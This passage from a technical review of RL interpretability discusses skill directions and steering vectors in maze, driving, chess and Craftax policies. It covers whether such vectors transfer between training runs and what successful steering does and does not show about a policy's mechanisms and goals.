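
They started from HILP, an earlier method that learns a map φ in which the distance between two states reflects how many steps it takes to get from one to the other. Each skill code z is a direction of length 1 in this map, and the policy earns

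r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

for a move from state s to s′. If z = (1, 0) and a step changes φ by (0.5, 0.2), the reward is 0.5.

Travel times depend on the walls, so two squares on either side of a wall may be far apart in φ, and following one direction may mean going up in one corridor and left in the next. The policy learns turns that suit the training maze but are wrong in a maze with different walls.

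Abbasfar and colleagues changed both the map and what the policy can see. They used bisimulation, the idea of treating two situations as equivalent if they behave alike. Their method has four parts, all trained on recorded movements:

1. A network ψ gives a code to each pair of a state and a goal. Two pairs get similar codes if similar actions lead from each state to its goal. The target distance is the difference between the two current actions plus γ times the distance between the pairs one step later.
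2. A new map φ learns from neighbouring states. The change in φ from one to the next has to match ψ for that step, after subtracting an average. The same action sequence therefore tends to move φ in the same direction wherever the agent is.
3. A third network, β, gives similar codes to states in which the same action would change φ by a similar amount. The recordings rarely contain exactly the same action in two states, so a learned model predicts what would have happened.
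4. The policy π(a | β(s), z) trains on the same reward as HILP, but receives β(s) instead of the full state. For the ant, β mostly keeps information about its posture and drops its location, so the policy has little opportunity to memorise the maze.

The researchers trained on one maze layout and tested on randomly generated ones. In the first test, they froze the skill policy and trained a new controller to choose codes in each new maze. The table shows how often the ant reached its goal. "Expert" recordings come from a noisy expert, "short" ones must be joined to reach distant goals, and "exploratory" ones are very low quality but cover much of the maze.

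| Recordings | Maze size | HILP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Medium | 58% | 92% |
| Expert | Large | 45% | 84% |
| Short | Medium | 59% | 88% |
| Short | Large | 65% | 79% |
| Exploratory | Medium | 79% | 85% |
| Exploratory | Large | 93% | 52% |

When the results include a simpler agent, a point that moves around the maze, the new method averaged 83% and HILP averaged 52%. A controller that chose ordinary actions instead of skills almost never succeeded. Other methods did better in some settings. HILP did far better in the large maze with exploratory recordings, and OPAL, which learns skills by imitation, reached 98% to 99% with the short recordings.

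In the second test, the method did not have to learn anything in the new maze. It received 50,000 states sampled from the maze, linked each to its nearest neighbours in φ, and found the shortest route through them. With the expert and short recordings, the ant reached 55% to 76% of its goals, compared with 1% to 18% for HILP. But HILP used its own planning procedure, so part of this gap may come from the planner rather than the skills. For the point agent, two other methods that planned directly with its coordinates did better than both this method and HILP.

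Both changes to HILP, the new map and hiding the ant's location, were necessary. In the large maze with expert recordings, HILP with just the new map succeeded 25% of the time. Hiding the ant's location but using its raw state in place of the map gave 28%. Combining the two changes gave 84%. On new goals in the training maze, the full method scored 66% and HILP 72%, so in this case the full method did better only when the walls changed.

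Abbasfar and colleagues also assigned four skills to the arrow keys, one for each direction along the map's two main axes. A person used the keys to guide the ant through a maze it had not encountered before. In this single demonstration, the keys had the same effect in the new maze, which shows how a stable direction can be useful to a user.

The new mazes had the same ant, physics and kind of goal as the training maze, so this is evidence of transfer to new layouts, not to a different environment. The researchers suggest that the approach could apply to robot arms, for example by making a skill for moving a kettle ignore whether the microwave is open, but they tested only mazes. The method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

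Researchers have tried all four kinds of transfer, except for a change of partner, on frozen policies that weren't trained to transfer. The evidence is strongest for new states and, for one football team, new opponents. For new layouts, the top-right vector provides only a few examples, and the high success rates over many runs come from skills trained to transfer. HILP's 52% shows that skills can transfer to some extent without such training. But nobody has tested both a vector added after training and Abbasfar and colleagues' skills in the same new mazes, so it isn't known how much training for transfer helps compared with finding a good direction later.

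## Whether directions carry over between training runs

If the maze network were retrained from a new random starting point, the second network might find the cheese just as often, but there would be no reason to expect its channel 55 to track the cheese. A cheese vector from the first network would have the right number of entries to add to the second, but it might do nothing useful. Steering the second network would require translating the vector or computing a new one.

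### The same policy with its units in a different order

Suppose a policy chooses between "up" and "down" using a hidden layer with two units. In training run A, the first unit's value becomes the logit for "up" and the second unit's becomes the logit for "down". In run B, training happens to produce the same two units in the opposite order.

For one observation, the activation is (3, 1) in run A and (1, 3) in run B. Both policies give "up" a logit of 3 and "down" a logit of 1, so both go up with probability 0.88. They agree on every other observation too, but they respond differently to the same vector, as the table shows for steering strength α = 2.

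| Vector added | Activation in run A | Probability of "up" in run A | Activation in run B | Probability of "up" in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 0.88 | (1, 3) | 0.88 |
| (1, 0) | (5, 1) | 0.98 | (3, 3) | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (3, 3) | 0.50 | (1, 5) | 0.98 |

The direction (1, 0) in run A therefore corresponds to (0, 1) in run B.

The same holds for a layer of any size. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units. If run A computes h = ReLU(W₁o + b₁) and then the logits W₂h, run B can have the parameters PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂P⁻¹. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so run B's activation is Ph, and its logits are W₂P⁻¹Ph = W₂h, the same as run A's. Adding αv to the activation in run A has the same effect as adding αPv to the activation in run B. A layer with 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, all of which give the same behaviour.

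*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives this reordering as one reason that averaging the weights of separately trained robot policies easily fails.

Units can differ between training runs in scale as well as order. In the earlier pair of one-unit networks that both return x, adding 1 to the hidden unit raises the output by 0.25 in one network and by 4 in the other. So even a vector that changes the right unit may need a different strength in each network.

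Separately trained networks probably differ by more than the order of their units. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which studied how to align such networks by reordering their units, conjectured that more general linear relationships connect the networks' activations. If so, it should be possible to estimate the relationship between two networks and use it to translate directions from one to the other.

### Translating a direction

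The proposed method starts with a set of anchors, which are observations that show both networks the same situations. If h_A(i) and h_B(i) are the two networks' activations for anchor i, least squares finds the matrix R and offset b that minimise

Σᵢ ‖Rh_A(i) + b − h_B(i)‖².

The direction v from network A then becomes Rv in network B. The offset plays no part, because a direction is a difference between activations and b cancels:

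(Rh₁ + b) − (Rh₂ + b) = R(h₁ − h₂).

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this rule to carry directions between language models.

In the two-unit example, suppose two anchors have activations (3, 1) and (0, 2) in run A, and (1, 3) and (2, 0) in run B. Without an offset, the only matrix that fits both anchors has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as required.

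A full matrix for the maze network's edited layer would have more than a billion entries, and determining them all would take a great many anchors. A common restriction is to make R orthogonal, so that it can rotate and reflect activations but not stretch them. The best orthogonal R can be computed directly. One subtracts each network's average activation, sums h_B(i)h_A(i)ᵀ over the anchors, factorises the sum as USVᵀ by singular value decomposition, and sets R = UVᵀ. However, an orthogonal map cannot correct for units that differ in scale.

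For Rv to work, the anchors must match, and they should vary in the feature that v represents. If the cheese never moves or disappears across the anchors, the fit may have little information about how to map the cheese vector. The relationship between the two networks' activations must also be close to linear, particularly along v. Least squares minimises the total error, so it can fit the largest variations well but miss a small one that determines the agent's action.

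Network B must also be capable of the behavior that the direction controls. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that robot policies from different training runs can behave differently. In a task that required inserting a peg into a hole, some policies learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. A policy that never learned this behavior may have no direction for it, even if the two networks' activations match well in general.

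### Joining one agent's encoder to another's controller

The best evidence that separate agents' latent spaces can be aligned comes from stitching experiments. Researchers split each policy into an encoder, the layers that process the image, and a controller, the layers that turn the result into an action. They then join one agent's encoder to another's controller. These experiments transfer whole encoders and controllers rather than skill directions.

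Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, describe each observation by its similarity to a set of anchors instead of by its activation. If x is the encoder's output and a₁, …, a_K are its outputs for the anchors, the controller receives

z = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_K)).

Reordering or rotating all the activations leaves these cosines unchanged, so two encoders that differ only by a rotation give the controller the same input. In the two-unit example, the cosine between the two anchors is 0.32 in both runs.

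However, R3L can't join existing ordinary agents together, because the controller has to learn from similarities from the start. The anchors' activations also change whenever training updates the encoder, so R3L averages them with their earlier values to keep the controller's input stable.

The group's later method, described in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), works on ordinary agents. It fits a matrix and an offset that translate one encoder's outputs into another's, much like the method for translating directions. To get matching anchors, the researchers either recolour the images or replay the same actions with the same random seed in two versions of the environment.

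The researchers tested both methods on CarRacing, a game in which the agent drives round a track seen from above. They varied the colour of the grass, the distance of the camera and the task. In the "slow" task, the car had to stay below a speed limit. In "scrambled", the actions had a different order, and in "no idle", the agent couldn't choose to do nothing. The table shows average returns ± standard deviations. The third column is for encoders and controllers joined without alignment, and the last is for ordinary agents trained on the whole combination of visuals and task.

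| Encoder | Controller | Joined directly | R3L | Semantic alignment | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass | Green grass, another run | 175 ± 304 | 781 ± 108 | 822 ± 62 | 829 |
| Red grass | Green grass | 157 ± 248 | 810 ± 52 | 859 ± 41 | 854 |
| Green grass | Blue grass | −4 ± 79 | 794 ± 61 | 829 ± 49 | 829 |
| Distant camera | Green grass | 152 ± 204 | 527 ± 142 | 714 ± 45 | 872 |
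| Green grass | Slow | 148 ± 328 | 268 ± 14 | 764 ± 287 | 996 |
| Green grass | Scrambled | 106 ± 217 | 781 ± 126 | 846 ± 66 | 879 |
| Green grass | No idle | 213 ± 201 | 824 ± 82 | 781 ± 72 | 889 |

The first row is the most relevant because its two agents differ only in their training run. Joining them directly gave an agent that drove badly, but with a linear translation it drove about as well as a normally trained agent. In this game, at least, much of the difference between runs is in how the networks arrange the same information.

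R3L did worst in the slow task. Stitching caused only part of the loss, because R3L agents scored just 624 in this task even when the encoder and controller had trained together. Semantic alignment did much better on average, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 287.

Stitching worked less well in other games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, normally trained agents scored 21. Agents stitched with R3L averaged between −7 and 8, with standard deviations of about 20, so some pairs won easily and others lost almost every point. In Boxing, the stitched agents averaged 11 to 66, compared with 95 or 96 for normally trained ones. In Breakout, they averaged 14 to 71, compared with 132 to 298, although R3L had already lowered scores there without stitching. Joining ordinary agents directly gave even lower scores in all three games.

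Semantic alignment largely failed in LunarLander, the spacecraft game that Remman and colleagues used. Agents trained normally scored 221 and 192 with the two background colours. Stitched agents scored between 8 and 52, even when both parts came from agents trained with the same background and gravity. When the controller came from an agent trained in weaker gravity, the scores were −242 and −204, hardly better than joining the parts directly. There are no R3L results for this game because the researchers couldn't train agents with R3L.

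The failure in LunarLander shows that a close match between activations doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Translation raised the average cosine between matching activations from at most 0.30 to at least 0.92 in both LunarLander and CarRacing. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that small errors in LunarLander push the craft off course until it crashes, whereas a car can recover.

Translating a skill direction could be easier than stitching, because the steered policy keeps its own encoder and a moderate error in Rv might only weaken the effect. It could also be harder, because a translation accurate enough for driving might still be wrong along a particular direction, especially one along which the anchors varied little.

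### Steering vectors in separately trained networks

No published study appears to have taken a steering vector from one control policy and tested it in another that was trained independently, with or without translating it first. In the closest result for robots, Oh and colleagues steered π0.5 with shifts from a version trained further by reinforcement learning. But that version started from the steered policy's weights, so the two shared most of their training.

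Shared training can keep vectors usable across language models too. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took reasoning-improving vectors from two fine-tuned relatives of a base model and added them, unchanged, to the base model. The vectors from the two relatives gave 38% and 32% of the improvement that the base model got from its own vectors.

The closest evidence on independent runs comes from small language models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine training runs of Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one run's activations reconstructed activations in another run's deeper layers less accurately than guessing the average would have. Once an orthogonal map fitted to a single batch of text aligned the two runs, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The match was still incomplete, because the activity of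 individual features in the two runs had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44.

McCann also added three contrast vectors from one Pythia run to models from other runs without translating them. As measured by KL divergence, the vectors changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed, but not whether they changed as intended.

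Results varied more in a tiny bracket-tracking network, where McCann gave all runs the same fixed input and output weights. One vector worked equally well in the other runs, another needed about four times the strength, and a third reduced accuracy at a strength that had no effect in its own run. A direction may therefore carry over unchanged if shared weights fix its meaning. McCann claims that the orthogonal map can also carry steering vectors between runs, but did not use it in these tests.

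McCann's map may not carry over to policies if the directions are in activations after a ReLU. The map acts on the residual stream, where two training runs can differ by a rotation and still behave alike, because the matrices through which the layers read and write the stream can compensate for the rotation. But rotating the activations after a ReLU generally changes what the network computes.

Translating steering vectors between models has worked for models that process images and text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) moved emotion vectors between models with different designs. When one of the two models was Ministral-3, corresponding vectors initially had a cosine similarity near zero. A map fitted to images of neutral faces raised it to between 0.64 and 0.72 and made steering work in both directions. A map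 fitted to 3,000 general photographs also worked, so the anchors don't always have to be chosen for the feature in question. These models can all easily be shown the same images, but matching observations for two agents can be harder to collect.

### Task arithmetic between different models

Task vectors are even harder to transfer than activation vectors between models with different architectures, because the models may not have the same number of weights. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoided this problem by recording how fine-tuning changes a model's outputs instead of its weights. They tested the method on image-text and audio-text matching models, but not on policies.

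An image–text model converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and measures their similarity by the cosine. Park and Cho fine-tune one model on a task, choose a set of pictures and phrases, and record how much each similarity changes:

U_ij = f_after(x_i) · g(p_j) − f_before(x_i) · g(p_j),

where f converts the picture x_i and g converts the phrase p_j. If the similarity between a satellite picture and the word "forest" rises from 0.20 to 0.28, the entry is 0.08. The table U has one row per picture and one column per phrase, whatever the model's internal design.

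The method transfers the task to another model by using regularised least squares to find a matrix A that produces the same changes there. It then replaces the weights W of the last image layer with (I + αA)W. For the second model, this requires the pictures and the category names, but not the correct category for each picture.

Park and Cho tested six families of models on eight image-classification tasks. Tables from different models fine-tuned on the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for tables from one model fine-tuned on different tasks. This suggests that a task changes different models in partly similar ways. Adding tables for two tasks, taken from two other models, raised accuracy on those tasks by 18.1 and 11.6 percentage points, which was 80% and 74% of the gain from using the receiving model's own tables. It also lowered accuracy on an unrelated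 test by about two points. Subtracting a task's table taken from another model lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on that task and by 4.5 points on the unrelated test. Random tables of the same size produced no transfer.

Two policies for the same game choose from the same actions, so a similar method for policies could record how fine-tuning changes the action probabilities on shared observations. Nobody has shown that this works. A policy's mistakes accumulate, so reproducing three quarters of the change at each step might not reproduce three quarters of the skill.

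### Computing the direction again

Poupart and colleagues applied PGS to three chess networks, Maia-1100, Maia-1500 and Maia-1900, which imitate players of different strengths. They computed new vectors for each network, so the experiment tests whether the method works on each one, not whether a vector can be moved between them. The table gives the average gain from each tactic's own vector, using the same measure as in the earlier chess comparison.

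| Network | PGS | ReFT | LoRA | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | 0.425 | 0.449 | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Maia-1500 | 0.403 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.382 |
| Maia-1900 | 0.418 | 0.428 | 0.414 | 0.412 |

PGS worked on all three Maia networks, but it ranked last on Maia-1100, first on Maia-1500 and second on Maia-1900. With all three tactics active, fine-tuning produced the largest gain on the first two networks and ReFT on the third. The experiment shows that the method can be reused on different networks, but it provides no evidence about whether a fork vector from one Maia network would help another.

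Poupart and colleagues carried over the data instead of the vector, computing passing vectors from another football team's matches. They took the gradients through the network they were going to steer, so the units' order didn't matter. The results for shots were mixed too. With vectors computed from the attacking team's matches, the defensive team's average number of shots rose from 7.2 to 13.8 a match, while the pressing team's fell from 10.6 to 8.2. The spread between matches was large in both cases.

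In chess, recomputing a direction takes only 40 puzzles per tactic, so translation would have to be very reliable to be worthwhile. Translation would be more useful where examples of the behaviour are scarce or dangerous to collect. The Maia networks would still be convenient for testing it, because any chess position can serve as an anchor for all three. Someone could translate Maia-1500's fork vector for Maia-1900 and compare it with the untranslated vector, a random vector and the vector computed for Maia-1900, all at the same action KL.

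## What successful control shows about how a policy works

A vector can make a chess network find more forks even if the network does not normally use that vector to find them. Successful control therefore does not by itself show how the network normally finds forks.

### Control, mechanism and goal

If adding a vector to a driving policy's activations makes the car slow down, the result could support any of three claims, each needing more evidence than the one before.

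| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Control: the vector slows the car | The car slows down more than it does with a random vector of the same size |
| Mechanism: the policy itself uses this direction to slow down | In ordinary driving, the activations move along the direction before the car slows, and blocking that movement makes the car slow less |
| Goal: the direction represents the aim of driving slowly | The policy keeps the car slow by whatever means the road requires, such as braking harder downhill, and the vector doesn't work by changing something else, such as the apparent distance to the next car |

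Someone who just wants the car to drive more slowly needs only the claim about control. The other two claims matter for predicting what the policy will do in untested situations.

A vector can control a policy even if the policy doesn't use that vector to make its own choices. In the two-route gridworld, PGS steered the policy towards the upper route. But the unsteered policy can't be choosing its route by shifting its activation along the PGS vector, because its activation at the fork is the same whichever route it takes.

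### The case for the stronger readings

An edit is more informative if it changes one behaviour and leaves similar ones alone. Researchers tested this with a network trained to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to avoid saws and moving enemies on its way to a coin. They identified which combinations of activations in one layer responded to each kind of object. They then changed the weights by hand to stop the network from detecting one kind, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels that the agent failed by hitting each kind of object.

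| Network | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

General damage to the network is unlikely to produce this pattern, so the activations were probably part of how the network avoided each object. But they were not the whole mechanism. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original network hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must still have detected many saws in some other way.

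Predictions made in advance are also valuable, because they prevent researchers from fitting an explanation to the result. Before trying the cheese vector on 14 other maze networks, Turner gave an 80% probability that the method would visibly work on at least seven. It worked in much the same way on every network that ever went out of its way to get cheese. This shows that the first network wasn't a fluke. But the prediction was only about whether the agent would seek cheese less, so its success is evidence that the method can control the agent, not that researchers understand how the policy works.

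*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a study of the key-collecting game Heist, came closer to predicting a mechanism. The researchers got the idea of adding a constant to redirect the agent from a pattern in the activations. The pattern predicted only part of the result, because they had to find by trial and error which constant led to which object.

The most complete evidence for a mechanism comes from a language model. GPT-2 Small can complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers found that some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words, detect whether the repeated name came first or second. These heads add this information to the residual stream, and heads in later layers use it to copy the other name.

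In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used two methods to find the direction that carries this information between the two groups of heads. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until copying the activation's value along it from one sentence into another changes the answer as intended. The second method computes which direction most affects the later heads' choice between the names. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Copying the value along the DAS direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order made the model choose the wrong name 75% of the time. The earlier heads also write to this direction.

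So the researchers knew which parts of the network write the signal, which parts read it, and what happens when its value changes. Nobody appears to have traced a policy's steering vector in this much detail. One obstacle is that such tracing needs pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, explains that it is hard to recreate slightly different versions of a situation when the agent acts at random and its surroundings keep changing.

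### Goals that probes could read but not change

The toy agent in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. The agent is a transformer (the type of network used in language models) with about five million weights. The researcher trained it for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which an agent earns rewards for achievements such as making tools and defeating monsters. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so training on the game might favor a policy that keeps track of its current goal.

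The researcher looked for such a goal by training linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. If the agent stored its goal in its activations, the weights of a successful probe might also work as a steering vector.

The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes that received only the raw observation. The agent's inventory and surroundings often make its next step obvious. For example, an agent holding a pickaxe next to stone will probably mine it. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

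The probe accuracies alone don't justify the researcher's conclusion that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. Suppose one unit did store "get stone next" and the agent set its value from whatever was in view. The baseline probe could then predict the goal just as well from the view. Equal accuracy is therefore consistent with both a stored goal and a direct reaction to the surroundings. A better test would use moments when the observation is the same but the goals differ, as with Kobayashi and colleagues' agents, which could stand on the same square while heading for different colours.

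The failed steering is better evidence against a stored goal, but only along the directions tested. A probe uses any activation that helps it predict, whether or not later layers use it.

Probe directions can steer other networks. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, used them on a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Changing the activations along these directions made it predict almost exactly the moves that would be legal on an altered board. The difference is probably that this network has to work out the board from a list of moves, whereas the Craftax agent receives its surroundings directly. The Othello result supports the mechanism claim, but it involves changing a represented board position rather than a goal.

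Changing the toy agent's weights worked much better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of it on 12 new rewards, such as for killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, with a penalty on how far the weights moved. The researcher then copied only the most changed weights back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough to match the fully fine-tuned agent's score.

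Copying the weights for two rewards at once generally made the agent pursue both. When the researcher repeated the fine-tuning five times from the same starting agent, many of the same weights changed each time, whereas five random selections of weights would have almost none in common. Related rewards also changed some of the same weights. The overlap between hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, for example, was considerable.

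This is strong evidence of control, but it doesn't show that those weights represented the goals before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can add a behaviour as well as strengthen an existing one, and the penalty may have helped concentrate the changes in a few weights. The overlap between repeats suggests that these weights have some special role in the original agent, but they might just have a large effect on many actions. One could test this by scrambling the "coal" weights in the original agent. If they serve that goal in particular, the agent should gather less coal but still hunt cows, and scrambling an equal number of random weights should not have the same effect.

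The comparison also does not show that intervening on weights works better than intervening on activations, because the researcher trained the weight changes to earn the new reward but trained the probes only to predict what the agent would do anyway. Comparing the weight changes with a PGS vector computed from the same rewards would have been fairer.

The researcher thinks the weight changes strengthened reflexes, such as mining coal whenever it is nearby, and did not redirect a general ability to plan. Each reward needed its own fine-tuning, and no common set of weights could direct the agent toward an arbitrary goal. Starting the edited agent without tools in a world with visible coal would test this interpretation. If the agent is planning to get coal, it should collect materials for a pickaxe sooner than the original agent does, whereas a reflex to mine nearby coal would not affect those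 earlier steps.

### Does the top-right vector change what the agent wants?

Turner writes that the top-right vector plausibly makes the maze agent want the corner more, where "want" means only that something steers the policy towards the corner in certain contexts. A reader of Turner's post suggested that the vector might instead change how the network perceives the maze. Turner made the vector by opening a corridor to the corner, so adding it may make the later layers respond as if the corridor were open. Another reader similarly objected that channel 55 might record where the cheese is rather than an attraction to it.

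The first reader illustrated the idea with a deliberately simple score. If x and y are a square's distances from the left and the bottom of the maze, the agent picks the reachable square with the highest value of

x + y + 10 (if the cheese is there).

Suppose the corridor is closed, the best reachable square near the corner has x + y = 20, and the cheese lies where x + y = 14. The agent goes to the cheese, because the cheese's total value of 24 is more than 20. It would turn towards the top right if it treated the corner, where x + y = 26, as reachable, or if x + y counted double and its perception of the maze stayed the same. The first change affects the agent's perception and the second affects its goals, but both lead it away from the cheese.

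Opening the corridor separates them. In the second row below, the corridor is open and the cheese is further up, where x + y = 18.

| Actual maze | Unmodified agent | Agent treats the corridor as open | x + y counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor closed | Cheese (24 to 20) | Corner (26 to 24) | Best reachable square (40 to 38) |
| Corridor open | Cheese (28 to 26) | Cheese (28 to 26) | Corner (52 to 46) |

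An experiment could use mazes in which the corridor is open but the agent still usually goes to the cheese. If adding the vector sends the agent to the corner, that favours the wanting explanation. If the vector has little effect in these mazes but works when the corridor is closed, that favours the perception explanation. As a control, the experimenter should also add random vectors that change the action distribution by the same KL divergence.

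The result could still mislead because adding the vector to a maze with an open corridor doubles the corridor signal, which might have its own effects. A second test could use a maze where the corridor is closed and its entrance is far from the best reachable square. The agent should go to the blocked entrance and push against the wall if the vector changes its perception, or go to the best reachable square if the vector changes its goal.

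Nobody appears to have run either test, and the existing results fit both readings. Adding the vector on the square where Turner computed it gives exactly the activation that a real corridor would produce. This supports the perception reading, but the network may already have turned the open corridor into a stronger attraction by that layer. The network may also not keep a map separate from preferences, in which case neither reading would fit.

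### An edit can use a pathway that is normally inactive

Even a direction that reliably changes behaviour in the intended way may not be part of the network's usual mechanism. Makelov and colleagues show why with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

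When the network runs on x = 1, its units are (1, 0, 1). We then copy in the value from x = 5 along a direction made of equal parts of the first two units. The difference along that direction comes entirely from the first unit, but the copying splits it equally between both. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the first two units carry the input to the output, although neither does.

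The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS on an MLP layer, a small ordinary network inside the transformer. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to choosing the name. At least 2,304 of its 3,072 activation dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. The table shows how much each copying operation reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

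| What the researchers copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three gave similar results, as we would expect if the direction is part of the mechanism. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and copying the whole activation didn't work at all. DAS found an even more effective direction after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the layer has learned.

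One possible reply is that the MLP layer contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the edit changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely, because such close cancellation should be rare. They also acknowledge that the label "illusory" depends on treating each layer as a natural unit. In the three-unit example, rotating the axes used to describe the activations makes the illusory direction look like the normal one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation.

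Tanyel and Ayvaz address why a single direction can have more effect than the whole activation that contains it, as it does in the right-hand column of the table. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If this holds approximately here, the rest of the activation contributes about −17 percentage points. DAS can therefore get a larger effect by leaving out the parts that reduce it, even if it hasn't found a purer version of the signal.

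A trained direction can change a model's answer more than replacing the whole input does, mostly because the usual training objective always rewards a larger effect. When one model judged film reviews, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across 14 models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess. The size of a trained direction's effect is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that direction.

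These results come from copying activations in language models. Steering a policy is slightly different because it can add a fixed vector. The vector's disconnected part then does nothing, since the size of the push doesn't depend on it. A PGS vector has no such part because it is an average of gradients. But either kind of vector could still push along a dormant direction. A simple check is to record how far the activations vary along the vector in ordinary episodes and compare this with the push. If the push goes far outside the normal range, the policy may be responding in a way that it never does without steering.

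### Where information sits and where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a network stores a fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing. Given the start of a sentence saying which city the Space Needle is in, the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The more the probability recovered, the more information about the fact those layers contained.

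They edited the facts with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix so that the model gives a different answer. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, the edits produced on average 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. But they did not work better for facts that tracing had located there. The correlation between edit success and the tracing results was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero in most others. Across the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing results explained only another 0.1%.

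Editing worked in almost every layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But this strengthens the objection, because if an edit succeeds in most layers, its success in one of them is weak evidence of where the fact is stored. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, editing success did become related to the tracing results, but choosing an early-to-middle layer without those results still worked better.

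Dormant pathways could explain this. In the later-middle layers of another language model, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits' success fell to almost nothing. ROME may therefore create a new route to the answer instead of modifying the part of the model that stores it. If so, ROME's success is poor evidence of where the fact is stored, although ROME is no worse as an editing method.

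The objection applies to policies in both directions. A layer from which a probe can read a subgoal may be a bad place to steer, as Kobayashi and colleagues found. Subtracting a task vector may stop a robot from opening a drawer without removing the skill, which could explain why the edited robot relearned it so quickly. Locating information can still help, as the CoinRun edits show, but researchers have to test the location by comparing edits there with edits elsewhere.

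### Predicting behaviour without intervening

Another way to test an explanation of a policy's goals is to use it to predict behaviour in new situations. In May 2026, Brown and Young did this for 298 maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using only a description of how each agent had been trained.

Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most then trained with a different object, and some mazes contained a distractor that earned no reward. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never been goals. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of the pairs left out of the fit.

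To predict these choices from the training history, Brown and Young introduced latent policy gradients. This method simulates training with only ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, in place of the agent's 4.8 million weights. If φ lists an object's features and w holds the ten numbers, the object's value is

V = φ · Sw,

where the matrix S describes how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects others. The predicted probability of reaching a lone object rather than nothing is e^V / (e^V + 1). Each simulated stage of training follows the gradient of expected reward, with an extra term that stops the goal's value from growing indefinitely.

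As a simplified example, suppose every feature starts at 0, all features learn equally fast without affecting one another, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a black cross, its value starts at 2 because of its shape, so black and cross each gain only 1 before training stops.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
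|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

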